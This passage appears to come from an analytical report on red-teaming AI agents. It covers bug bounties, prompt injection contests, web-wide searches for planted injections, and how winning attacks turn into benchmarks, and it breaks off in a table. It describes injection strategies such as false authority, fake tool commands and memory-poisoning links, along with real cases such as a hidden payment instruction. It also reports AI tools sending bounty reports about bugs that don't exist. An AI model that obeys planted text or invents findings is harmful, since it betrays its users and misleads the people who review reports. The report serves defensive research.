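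AI-generated reports have caused the most visible trouble in bounties for ordinary software. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bounty in January 2026 after receiving seven AI-generated submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said he wanted to reduce the noise. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, says that Google warned in March of a surge in AI-written reports, some of them about bugs that didn't exist or hardly mattered.

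On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its bounty for open-source software. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the pause came after the reports had "overwhelmed reviewers". Google still accepts open-source reports about supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with the components that go into a product. Intel has also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, the company hasn't confirmed why.

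The same kind of tool also finds many real bugs. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its regular March 2026 update and 966 in September's, and links the rise to Microsoft's use of a new Anthropic model. A company that closes its bounty to stop reports of invented bugs will therefore also lose reports of some real ones.

Only part of this applies to bounties for agents. A false report of a software bug can take an expert hours to dismiss, because the expert has to work out whether an attacker could reach the code. A hijacking report has to include text that makes an agent do something visible, and staff can try that text in a test account and see whether it works. The 50% rule helps here, since an attack that fails eight times in a row is very unlikely to meet it. Microsoft also asks for the identifier of the conversation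 where the attack happened, which should let its staff look up what Copilot did and makes inventing a transcript fairly pointless.

Reproducing an attack still takes work if it depends on a particular set of connectors, files and settings. A true report may look false if it leaves one of them out.

Agent bounties may also attract a flood of valid but repetitive reports. Anyone with a working attack can ask a language model for a thousand rewordings, and many of them may work. Unlike hallucinated reports, those that work would pass a simple replay. Staff or their software would then have to decide which ones describe a new weakness, and the definition of a duplicate is vaguest in such cases. It is too early to say how serious this problem will be. Google's suggestion that hunters try its other bounties may send some of the automated reports to its AI bounty.

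Higher rewards could bring in more bad reports, since they attract careless hunters as well as skilled ones. OpenAI's quality bonus, by contrast, gives a hunter with one good finding a reason to spend another day on the demonstration, but hunters still lose nothing by sending a bad report. A company could also limit how many reports a newcomer may send until one proves valid, though this might annoy the few who have found two real flaws.

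### Permission to attack and permission to publish

Attacking a live service without permission may break its terms of use and, in many countries, computer misuse law. Contest entrants face less of this risk because the organiser built the targets for them to attack. A bounty hunter depends on the company's permission, and often on a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

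OpenAI's 2024 rules authorise testing that complies with its policy. Hunters must stay within scope, avoid violating anyone's privacy or destroying data, and promptly report what they find. OpenAI's general disclosure policy says it values hackers who act in good faith. Microsoft offers a legal safe harbour with its Copilot bounties.

This protection is weakest where agents differ most from older software, in their connections to other companies' services. An agent may read a calendar run by one company and save files with another, but its developer can give permission to test only its own systems. OpenAI says that anyone testing risks from MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, must comply with the terms of any third parties involved. If the calendar company forbids security testing, the hunter in the example has OpenAI's permission to attack the agent but no permission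 to send the invitation. Cautious researchers may avoid testing connectors for this reason, so the reports will cover least one of the routes that real attackers can use.

It is also unclear whether the policy covers research that the bounty doesn't pay for. For example, a scholar might want to measure the success rate of a hijacking that works about 2% of the time, which would take hundreds of attacks on a live product and earn no reward. Most scholars would rather not need a lawyer to tell them whether this counts as testing "in compliance with this policy."

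Disclosure comes after the fix. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, hunters must keep the details confidential until the company's security team releases them, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. For some flaws, OpenAI reserves a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and keeps it private until it publishes an advisory. OpenAI credits the reporter in the advisory on request.

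A CVE entry suits a flaw that is present in one version and gone in the next. If OpenAI adds a confirmation step before the agent sends attachments, the entry can record that. If it retrains the model so that the calendar attack works 3% of the time instead of 60%, people can disagree about whether the flaw is fixed, and publishing the attack text would help anyone willing to try it a few dozen times. Vendors have a fair reason to keep such attacks secret, but secrecy prevents customers from finding out how exposed they were and other developers from learning of an attack that may work on their own agents.

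Some attacks work on several companies' models. The most versatile template in the late-2025 contest broke nine models, which the organisers could see because all the models were in the same contest. A hunter who sends the same template to one company's bounty helps only that company. Microsoft tells hunters to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, so an outsider looking at Copilot has to guess whether the fault lies in the model or in what Microsoft built around it.

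Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that such flaws should be treated as a shared problem. They propose a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. They want developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and they call for a way to send each report to every company it may affect.

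The proposal would help with several of the gaps described above. A broad programme could accept the 2% attack, even without paying for it, and a standard form could include fields for the number of tries, the connectors and the settings. Sharing reports is harder to arrange. A central collection of working attacks would attract thieves, and any company that received a report could leak it before the others had finished their fixes. Companies would also have to tell competitors about their own weaknesses. Software vendors have coordinated fixes for common flaws for many years, but they can usually agree on when a patch is ready. With a hijacking, one company may be satisfied with a 3% success rate while another's is still 40%, and somebody would have to decide when to release the details.

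## How closely crowd attacks resemble real attackers

A developer can use a crowd's attacks to show that a weakness exists or to estimate how often deployed agents will be compromised. For the first purpose, it hardly matters who wrote the attack. If an entrant can make a mail assistant hide a contract deadline, a criminal can too, even if none has tried yet. The developer should still repeat the attack before acting on it, because Dziemian and colleagues found that many winning attacks from the late-2025 contest did not work reliably when rerun on the same model.

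A successful crowd attack shows that an agent has a weakness. Estimating how often real attackers will exploit it also requires knowing how many attackers there are, what tools they have and whether they would try that kind of attack.

A contest's success rate describes what its entrants did, and anyone who applies it to criminals has to argue that the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 as the chance that a malicious email will work on it, because entrants spread their effort unevenly across models and strategies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that many red-teaming claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements with low validity. They draw on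 measurement theory from the social sciences, which deals with whether a number represents what people use it to describe. Their running example is jailbreaking, but the same concern applies to hijacked agents.

### Entrants and thieves

| | Entrant in the late-2025 contest | Real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reads the conversation and knows the exact harmful action | Has to guess most of the victim's situation |
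| Goal | The harm that the organiser chose | Anything worth having |
| Feedback | The agent's response to every attempt | Little from the victim, plenty from a test account |
| Time | Three weeks for 41 scenarios | As long as the target seems worth it |
| Punishment | None | Possible prosecution |
| Access | One fixed gap, in text the agent is sure to read | Any route, but the text has to reach the agent |

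Entrants' clearest advantage over real attackers is inside knowledge. Dziemian and colleagues note that a real attacker would need separate reconnaissance to learn the identifier of a particular email or the names of the agent's tools. The tool names are probably easier to learn, because anyone can open an account with the same assistant and study how it behaves. The victim's mailbox is much harder to get into, and an attacker who can already read it has less reason to hijack the assistant. Real attackers will therefore tend to choose harms that need no inside information, such as telling the assistant to forward the latest invoice, which works without an identifier.

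An attacker who plants text on a web page may never find out whether an agent read it, but can make up for some of that missing feedback by trying the attack on a test account until it works, much as a bounty hunter does. These trials won't reproduce the victim's other mail, settings or exact request, so an attack that works every time on the test account may still fail against the victim.

Real attackers can spend more time on a target than the contest entrants could. Entrants divided three weeks among dozens of scenarios and 13 models, and many presumably had jobs. A criminal group could spend three months on a single popular product. It could also use scripts, share methods among its members and send follow-up messages, none of which the contest allowed.

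The risk of punishment probably makes real attackers more cautious than contest entrants. An entrant loses a minute on a failed attempt, while a failed malicious email may alert the victim or the mail provider, which can block the sender and warn the agent's developer. A careful attacker therefore has a reason to run conspicuous experiments in private and send only the version that worked. But some criminals may have a stronger motive than any contest can offer, since the late-2025 entrants were competing for shares of $40,000 and a successful theft from one company could be worth far more.

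The organisers also put the entrants' text in front of the agent, which real attackers must do themselves. An email has to get past a spam filter, and a web page has to turn up when an agent searches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers began by manipulating search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find their sites. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. A contest can't measure how often attackers succeed in reaching an agent, because no entrant has to do it.

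### Is the contest rate an upper bound?

Because entrants could see the conversation, Dziemian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability". This is partly convincing. The same people attacking the same models should succeed less often if they can't see the conversation, and less often still if developers switch on the filters that the organisers had asked them to switch off.

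But the rate depends on the entrants' skill as well as their knowledge. The published rate is an average over all attempts, including first tries, wild guesses and the efforts of people who gave up after an evening. The best attacker may succeed more often than that, so the average can't be treated as an upper bound.

The contest's own data contradict the supposed upper bound. When the organisers replayed their selection of winning attacks on each model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with success rates of 0.5% and 8.5% in the contest. Somebody who obtained that collection could exceed the bound about fivefold in the same scenarios without writing any new attacks. A more talented attacker might do better still, and so might software, since the automated attacker in *GPT-Red* did much better than human red-teamers on some tasks.

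The concealment rule also makes the published rates too low for some real attackers, because it excludes attacks that the agent revealed in its reply. The rates understate how often a thief would succeed if he needed only one file and didn't mind being noticed afterwards, even if he were no more skilled than the average entrant.

Attackers as skilled as the entrants, working from outside against an agent with its filters on, would probably succeed less often at concealed single-turn attacks than the entrants did. The success rate for the strongest attackers is unknown.

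An organiser could measure how much seeing the whole conversation helps attackers by showing it to only half the entrants. The other half would know only what a stranger could, such as the product's name and the sort of job it does. If the second group succeeded a tenth as often on the same scenarios and models, the published success rates would need a large downward adjustment. Data from the late-2025 contest can't show the difference because every entrant saw the whole conversation.

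### Hostile text on the open web

The other way to study real attackers is to look for text they have already planted. Several security companies and one academic team published results from such searches between February and April 2026.

Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different ready-made prompts, from 31 companies, intended to alter the assistant's memory. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used data from its own systems and described 12 cases in detail. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten web pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for a few stock phrases addressed to AI models.

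Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. A program picked out pages containing phrases familiar from such attacks, Gemini classified whether the suspicious text fit the rest of the page, and people checked what was left. The later steps were necessary because most of the program's matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

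*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the fullest count of injections. The researchers searched about 1.2 billion addresses, roughly half of the archive's October 2025 snapshot, for nearly 4,000 phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches in groups, then one by one where necessary, and rejected more than half. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. The researchers found roughly 3,300 more injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

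Most of the people who planted these texts were not trying to steal anything. In the archive, site operators wrote about 81% of the injections, and visitors' comments and posts accounted for only 1.8%. The most common template is a request for random numbers. Across the whole collection, Khodayari and colleagues count about 4,000 prompts meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 meant to expose AI bots and 1,500 meant to improve somebody's reputation. A site owner who wants a scraper to produce nonsense is attacking the agent, but usually isn't trying to harm the agent's user.

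Google found a similar mixture. Some authors were playing pranks, some wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others were promoting a business. One tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Only a small number tried to steal data, and several others tried to delete the user's files. In Unit 42's telemetry, the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). These figures measure what attackers were trying to do, not how often they succeeded.

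The 31 companies in Microsoft's sample were all real businesses, including a security vendor. They put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their pages, and the prompt behind each button also included an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate such links, so a marketing department needs no technical skill to make one. The contest's format ruled out attacks of this kind, in which the user clicks the button, the text arrives as the user's own request, and the company benefits in a later conversation.

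Some cases look plainly criminal. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page that sold military-style glasses with a fake discount and invented comments. The page contained hidden instructions for AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. It made 24 separate injection attempts, concealed in different ways. The attacker seems to have had little feedback and put in everything at once, whereas a contest entrant would have tried one method at a time and moved on when it failed. Another page was meant to make an agent with access to payments send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 and Sewani both describe that page, so adding up cases across reports would count some twice.

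### How skilled were they, and did it work?

Contest entrants would recognize the techniques on these pages. Unit 42 puts 85.2% of what it saw under social engineering, which includes false claims of authority and requests disguised as security tests. Contest entrants also used false authority constantly. The web pages mostly lack tailoring, since their owners write for any model that reads the page, while an entrant wrote for one agent in the middle of one task. Page owners also repeat one another, as 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed.

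Google judged the attacks to be unsophisticated. It did not see a significant number of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. If criminals were keen to hijack agents through public web pages, copying those prompts would have been an obvious first step.

Sewani is more alarmed, describing the technique as "actively weaponized" and the shared templates as a sign of organised tooling. The ten pages are weak evidence for this. One page, which he classes as an attempt to steal a secret key, also instructs the AI not to reveal "the flag". That is the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, so the page may be a puzzle. Another page's contents are labelled "AI funnies", which he reads as cover in case somebody inspects the code, but the label may be a joke. A template that appears on many sites could come from a criminal toolkit or from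 people copying a prank.

None of the four companies shows an agent harming its user. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled a working ad-review system. It rated each case's severity by the author's intent because it could see little of what had succeeded. Sewani shows what the pages contain, but no agent acting on them. Microsoft's examples of the danger, a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier and a small firm that loses its reserves in cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Microsoft also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed as protections improved.

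Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey this kind of text in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised web pages supplied in four formats. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, but fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, presumably because the model could then tell a hidden comment from an article. So even crude text sometimes works, but a developer can prevent many of these failures by changing how the harness passes pages to the model.

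These percentages cover nearly the same range as the contest's 0.5% to 8.5%, but the resemblance means very little because the models were different and the failures were not equally serious. A summariser that obeys a stray request has done something much less serious than an agent that runs a harmful command and hides it. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this sort of comparison.

### What the searches miss

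The low sophistication of the attacks found in these searches is partly a result of how the researchers looked. All but one of the searches relied heavily on known patterns, or on telemetry whose selection outsiders can't check, and a search for crude phrases will mostly find crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task directly, but many of the phrases they searched for do exactly that. An attacker who disguises an instruction as a routine step in the user's own work doesn't need such phrases and would probably escape notice.

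They also looked mainly at public pages. Google notes that the archive omits most social media and sites that require a login or block crawlers. It also doesn't include private email, shared documents or calendar invitations. A thief targeting a particular company would put an attack in these places, and the most valuable agents do much of their reading there. Microsoft did examine email, but only for links that open an AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt.

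Even a perfect search of web pages for attack text would not show whether an agent obeyed it. That is recorded in the user's or developer's logs, if anyone kept them. The victim of a well-concealed attack may not notice it and so can't report it, which means the most successful attacks may be the least likely to come to light.

Page counts are also a poor measure of how many agents encounter an attack. One template in the academic collection appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so a decision by one or two site operators accounts for nearly a tenth of all the injections. A single page that thousands of agents visit each day would count only once, even though it matters more for estimating risk.

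The searches are therefore good evidence that pranks, promotion and efforts to deter bots are common on the public web, but much weaker evidence that skilled attacks on mailboxes are rare. Google repeated its scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though it doesn't give the numbers behind the percentage. It expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers can automate much of their work.

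### Weighting the attacks

Simple arithmetic shows how far a contest rate can be from the risk in use. Sort all attacks into types. For each type a, let q(a) be its share of the attacks that real attackers send, and let s(a) be the chance that an attack of that type succeeds. The chance that a randomly chosen real attack succeeds is then

R = Σ q(a) s(a)

where Σ means adding up over all the types. A contest measures something else. Its average uses c(a), the share of each type among the crowd's attempts:

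C = Σ c(a) s(a)

R and C would differ whenever the crowd and the criminals preferred different types of attack, even if every type worked equally well inside and outside the contest.

In an invented example, elaborate attacks tailored to the agent succeed 2% of the time, and crude ones succeed 0.1% of the time.

| | Success rate | Crowd's mix | Real attackers' mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate | 2% | 90% | 5% |
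| Crude | 0.1% | 10% | 95% |
| Average success rate | | 1.81% | 0.195% |

The crowd's average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 1.81%. The real attackers' average is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.195%. The contest therefore overstates the risk about ninefold, even though the agent is the same and the measurements contain no errors.

The gap can also narrow without any change to the agent. If the criminals improved until half their attacks were elaborate, their success rate would rise to 1.05%, fairly close to the contest figure that a developer might have dismissed as unrealistic.

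The mix of attacks in a contest may differ from the mix that real attackers use. A contest organiser could publish a success rate for each type of attack, so that anyone with an estimate of the real mix could recalculate the average. Pollsters make the same correction when too many of their respondents are retired. They weight the result for each age group by that group's share of the population.

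In practice this is difficult. The late-2025 organisers published a rate for each strategy, but most of those rates are so similar that changing the mix would hardly move the average. How closely the attacker tailored the text to the agent and the task seems to matter more, but the published strategies don't distinguish attacks on that basis. The real mix is just as uncertain, since the web searches find mainly crude attacks and count pages rather than how often agents encounter them. The success rate s(a) probably also differs between the two settings. An elaborate attack should succeed more often when the attacker can read the whole conversation than when they have to guess.

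Reweighting also can't recover a type of attack that the crowd never tried. Suppose that 10% of real attacks work through the assistant's long-term memory, as the promotional links in Microsoft's sample do, and that the contest had no such scenarios. The other 90% follow the real attackers' mix in the table and contribute 0.9 × 0.195%, or about 0.18%. If attacks on memory never work, the overall success rate is 0.18%. If they always work, it is 10.2%. The contest data are consistent with both, and the only remedy is for somebody to test attacks on memory. (A pollster who interviewed nobody under 30 is in the same position.)

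Even an accurate R gives only the risk per attack, and the number of compromised agents also depends on how many attacks they encounter. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would come across one of the pages in the academic study about three times a year, and would usually find a prank or a notice to bots. But agents don't choose pages at random, and some attackers manipulate search rankings to make such encounters more likely. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for email.

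### Realistic adversaries or skilled players

CAISI argues that contests show how defences will hold up against real adversaries. It reasons that real attackers keep searching for new methods and adapt them to each target. Contest entrants do both, which a fixed list of attacks can't, so a contest gives "a better opportunity" to test defences. CAISI's case for contests over fixed lists is strong, and it is most convincing for what CAISI calls "dedicated adversaries". A criminal group with a test account, several months and one valuable target would behave much like a contest entrant, and might well be more dangerous.

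The opposing argument is that contests measure skill at a game, because entrants learn what the judges accept and write for them. For example, a criminal would probably gain little from getting an agent to repeat "week-end" a hundred times. Real theft also requires skills that leaderboards don't record, such as choosing a victim, getting an agent to read the malicious text and turning a stolen file into money. A criminal with those skills may find it easier to send a person an ordinary phishing email than to hijack an agent.

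Both arguments have merit, but they concern different attackers. A contest prepares a company for determined attackers much better than a fixed list of tests does, and it would be reckless to ignore a successful attack because the person who found it was competing for points. But without some knowledge of who is attacking and how, the success rate of attacks in a contest is nearly useless for forecasting how many customers will lose files next year.

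Contest attacks may also be more useful for predicting future attacks than for representing present ones. Google did not find significant numbers of attacks using the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025 on the pages it searched, which suggests that real attackers on the web lag behind specialists. Contests will still miss some future attacks. For example, marketers had already found a use for assistants' memories that a one-turn contest could not have revealed.

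Developers probably have the best evidence of how crowd attacks compare with real ones. They could search the logs of their deployed agents for texts that resemble the contest's winning templates, then check how often those texts appeared and what the agents did next. This would let them estimate the real mix of attacks and their success rates from the same agents over the same period. The search would include customers' mail, so developers would need either the customers' consent or a way to run it without anyone reading the messages. It would also miss attacks unlike any in the contest, but developers could catch some of those by taking a random sample of their agents' harmful actions and tracing each one back to the text that caused it.

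## How winning attacks become benchmarks

A contest leaves its organiser with thousands of successful attacks. Replaying all of them on every new model would be expensive, and some are near-copies of others or succeeded only because the judge was lenient. The organiser therefore has to choose which attacks to keep in the benchmark, and that choice affects every score it later produces.

### Choosing what to keep

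The spring 2025 challenge ended with about 62,000 successful attacks. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers put the submissions through a stricter language model judge, then sampled up to five attacks for each pair of model and scenario. The resulting Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark contains 4,700 attacks. The maximum for 22 models and 44 scenarios was 4,840, so almost every pair had all five.

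The organisers of the late-2025 contest for indirect attacks raised the limit to nine per pair but collected only 2,679 attacks, out of roughly 4,500 possible after allowing for the models that skipped some scenarios. They don't describe a second, stricter judgement, so some lenient verdicts from the contest may have carried over. Their software removed duplicates by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text, which would miss copies that differed by even one character.

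Most of the missing attacks would have targeted the stronger models, which entrants had rarely broken. Dziemian and colleagues list the number of attacks for each model.

| Model that the attack had broken | Attacks in the benchmark | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 12.8% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 315 | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 10.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 272 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 253 | 9.4% |
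| SecAlign 70B | 217 | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 211 | 7.9% |
| Grok 4 | 182 | 6.8% |
| GPT-5 | 163 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 109 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 1.6% |

The first seven models supplied 70% of the set. The imbalance would have been much worse without the limit of nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about 28 times as many breaks as Opus 4.5 in the contest, but only eight times as many in the benchmark.

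A model's score on the benchmark is the share of all the attacks that work on it. Let n(s) be the number of attacks that came from model s, N the total, and t(s) the share of those attacks that work on the model under test. The score is then

T = Σ [n(s) / N] t(s)

The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 have a weight of 44/2,679, or 1.6%. Suppose that 70% of them work on some new model, while only 2% of the others do. The new model's score is 0.016 × 70% + 0.984 × 2%, or about 3.1%, which looks excellent. If each of the 13 source models had the same weight, the score would be 7.2%. A customer couldn't tell from either figure that most of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also work on the new model, so a developer should report the score for each source separately.

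### One try, ten tries, a hundred

The ART organisers replayed attacks from the contest on 19 models. These included all the publicly available contest models and some newer ones that entrants had never attacked, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. For each model, the organisers measured the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. After one query, the share was between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. After ten queries, it was close to 100% for most models.

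The increase in success rate from one query to ten is about what you would expect if each attack succeeds or fails independently. If each has a 30% chance of working, at least one of ten will work 97% of the time.

The result for a hundred queries is less impressive than it sounds. ART has about 107 attacks per scenario, so if each query uses a different one, a hundred queries try nearly all of them. For a model that was in the contest, the 107 include about five that had already broken it in that scenario, so it could hardly avoid failing. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which are a fairer test because nobody in the contest had written attacks for them.

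### Transfer mostly runs one way

Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 attacks on all 13 contest models, and also on Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without step-by-step reasoning. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 51% on Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Success rates also differed greatly between attacks that had broken strong models and attacks that had broken weak ones.

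| Attacks that had broken | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

About 67 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least 22 of them were among the 44 that had succeeded against it before, so those 44 attacks, which make up 1.6% of the benchmark, account for about a third or more of its failures.

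The spring challenge showed the same pattern, and CAISI also reports that attacks transferred from robust models to weaker ones but not the other way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* adds that models from the same developer tend to fail on the same attacks. In his talk on agent security, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models, depending on the pair.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that beats strong safety training exploits something basic in how models follow instructions. Selection alone may explain much of the transfer pattern. Weak and strong attacks both work on an easy model, so most of the successful attacks on it will be ordinary, while only strong ones work on Opus 4.5. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't separate them. Entrants may also have developed an attack on an easy model and then adapted it for a hard one, which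 would make transfer look more common than it is.

The range of 44% to 81% comes from only 44 texts. With so few, the true rate behind the 44% could easily be as low as 30% or as high as 59%, and the uncertainty is greater if several texts are versions of one idea. The zero for Qwen's attacks is more reliable because it comes from 276 texts, and the true rate there is probably below about 1%.

A developer who can run only a few hundred replays should therefore start with attacks that broke the strongest models. Some attacks that broke other models are also worth including, because the best strategies against open models differed somewhat from those against GPT and Claude. A model that resists the Opus attacks may still have a weakness of its own.

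The strategies that did best in the contest differed slightly from those that transferred best. Planted tool commands, false markers and invented conversations each worked about 30% of the time on replay, compared with 27% for imitated reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues think imitated reasoning may transfer less well because the expected format differs between models. They also warn that these averages mostly describe attacks on weaker models.

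### Winning attacks that fail the second time

Many attacks failed when replayed against the model they had originally broken. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, about the same as on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL. An attack can fail on replay even if the developers fixed nothing, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. The same input can lead to a harmful action on one run and a warning on the next. Language models used as judges may also give slightly different scores to similar replies.

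Choosing only winners makes the drop larger. Suppose entrants try 1,000 attacks once each, and 100 of them work 80% of the time while the other 900 work 10% of the time. The first run produces 80 + 90 = 170 breaks. If the organiser reruns those 170, about 64 + 9 = 73 will succeed, or 43%. More than half the winners fail the second time, although neither the model nor the attacks have changed. The organiser can't tell the 90 lucky attacks from the 80 strong ones without rerunning them.

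This makes a simple pass or fail test of a single attack misleading. If the attack works half the time, the model will pass half the time even if its developer changes nothing. A developer who sees last month's failure turn into a pass may wrongly conclude that an update helped, and one who keeps rerunning a failed test will get a pass after two runs on average. Five runs are much more reliable, since an attack that works half the time fails all five only 3% of the time.

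Single runs distort the overall average less, because most of the random variation cancels out over 2,679 attacks. For a model that scores near 50%, the random error is about two percentage points either way, or somewhat more if many attacks share a template. Dziemian and colleagues tried each attack only once per model because of the cost, and say that combining several runs would give a more stable result.

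Developers should state a pass mark as the maximum number of times an attack may succeed in a set number of runs. The only sensible limit may be zero in 100 if the attack causes the permanent loss of a tax file, but a developer might tolerate two or three if it only marks an email as read.

### Who may read the attacks

If an organiser publishes every attack, other researchers can repeat the test, check for judging errors and try the attacks on new models. But criminals can also use the published attacks, and developers can train their models on them, so a good score may show only that a model has learned to resist those particular attacks. Keeping the attacks private reduces both risks, but then everyone else has to trust the organiser's results.

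ART's organisers wanted to publish some material and keep some private. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* promises a public release of the test cases along with a private leaderboard, but also says that ART will remain a private leaderboard. The two statements are consistent if "test cases" means the scenarios without the attacks, though the paper doesn't say this explicitly.

The organisers of the late-2025 competition published the software and scenarios without the attack texts, so that anyone can test their own attacks, and they offer to run the full benchmark on request. They separately published 95 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, which they chose because the attacks had failed on every closed model.

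This choice limits misuse, but it also makes the public sample nearly useless for testing the products most companies buy. The 95 attacks should almost always fail on the Claude and GPT models from the contest, because the organisers picked attacks that failed on them. A few may still work, since each attack was tested for transfer only once. The sample is more useful for checking that the software runs or for studying Qwen.

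The rule also protected the closed models of companies that sponsored the contest and left Qwen users more exposed. The organisers can reasonably defend this because anyone can download Qwen and practise attacks on it privately, but people who have built agents on an open model may disagree.

Microsoft released the submissions from its LLMail-Inject contest as a public dataset, so researchers can reclassify the attacks and check the original verdicts, which they can't do with ART. But contestants wrote the attacks for Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, and any developer has since been free to train on them, so the dataset is a doubtful way to compare current models. It is still a good record of how people attack a mail assistant.

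Dziemian and colleagues mention another large crowdsourced collection for agent security, the b3 benchmark by Bazinska and colleagues (2026). The b3 paper, *Breaking Agent Backbones*, focuses on the language model inside an agent, so a model can do well on the benchmark and still be unsafe in a carelessly built harness.

Developers may already have seen part of a private benchmark that tests their models. After the late-2025 contest, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones. Attacks on the open-weight models make up 957 of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks, so each developer was entitled to see those 957 plus any on its own models.

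| Developer | Attacks on its own closed models | Attacks it could see | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 337 | 1,294 | 48% |
| OpenAI | 272 | 1,229 | 46% |
| Amazon | 587 | 1,544 | 58% |

Sharing the attacks is a main purpose of the contest, since developers need to see them to fix the weaknesses they exploit. But a later model from one of these companies may have been trained on about half the test, while a model from a competitor that took no part would have been trained on none of it. A benchmark could avoid this by withholding some of the attacks on each model from all developers and reporting the score on those attacks separately.

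### What developers report

The organisers deal with leaked and ageing attacks mainly by running new rounds. They promised to aim for quarterly updates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August, so the contest has run more often than planned.

Developers publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's tests and risks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. In June, Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan. In September, it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic released the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos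 5.2 on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

It is hard to see a trend in a series of records like this. If the attacks changed between cards, a lower success rate may mean a stronger model or weaker attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is more robust to prompt injection, which it measured partly with a new benchmark. Results on a new benchmark can't be compared with those of older models unless someone runs the older models on it too.

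Comparing companies is harder still. VentureBeat compared several companies' documents in 2026. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, from May, reported results from ART, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade and an internal browser test with 129 environments. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April, reported results from an internal test of connectors. A customer could learn little from comparing these results about which model was harder to hijack. Gray Swan's public Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, should help because one organisation applies the same method to models from many companies.

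### How attacks age

Reflection's report on Beam includes results from both an old attack and an attacker that could adapt. For the old attack, Reflection planted one fixed message from AgentDojo, written to look as if it came from the user, in 949 episodes for each model.

| Model | Success of the old attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
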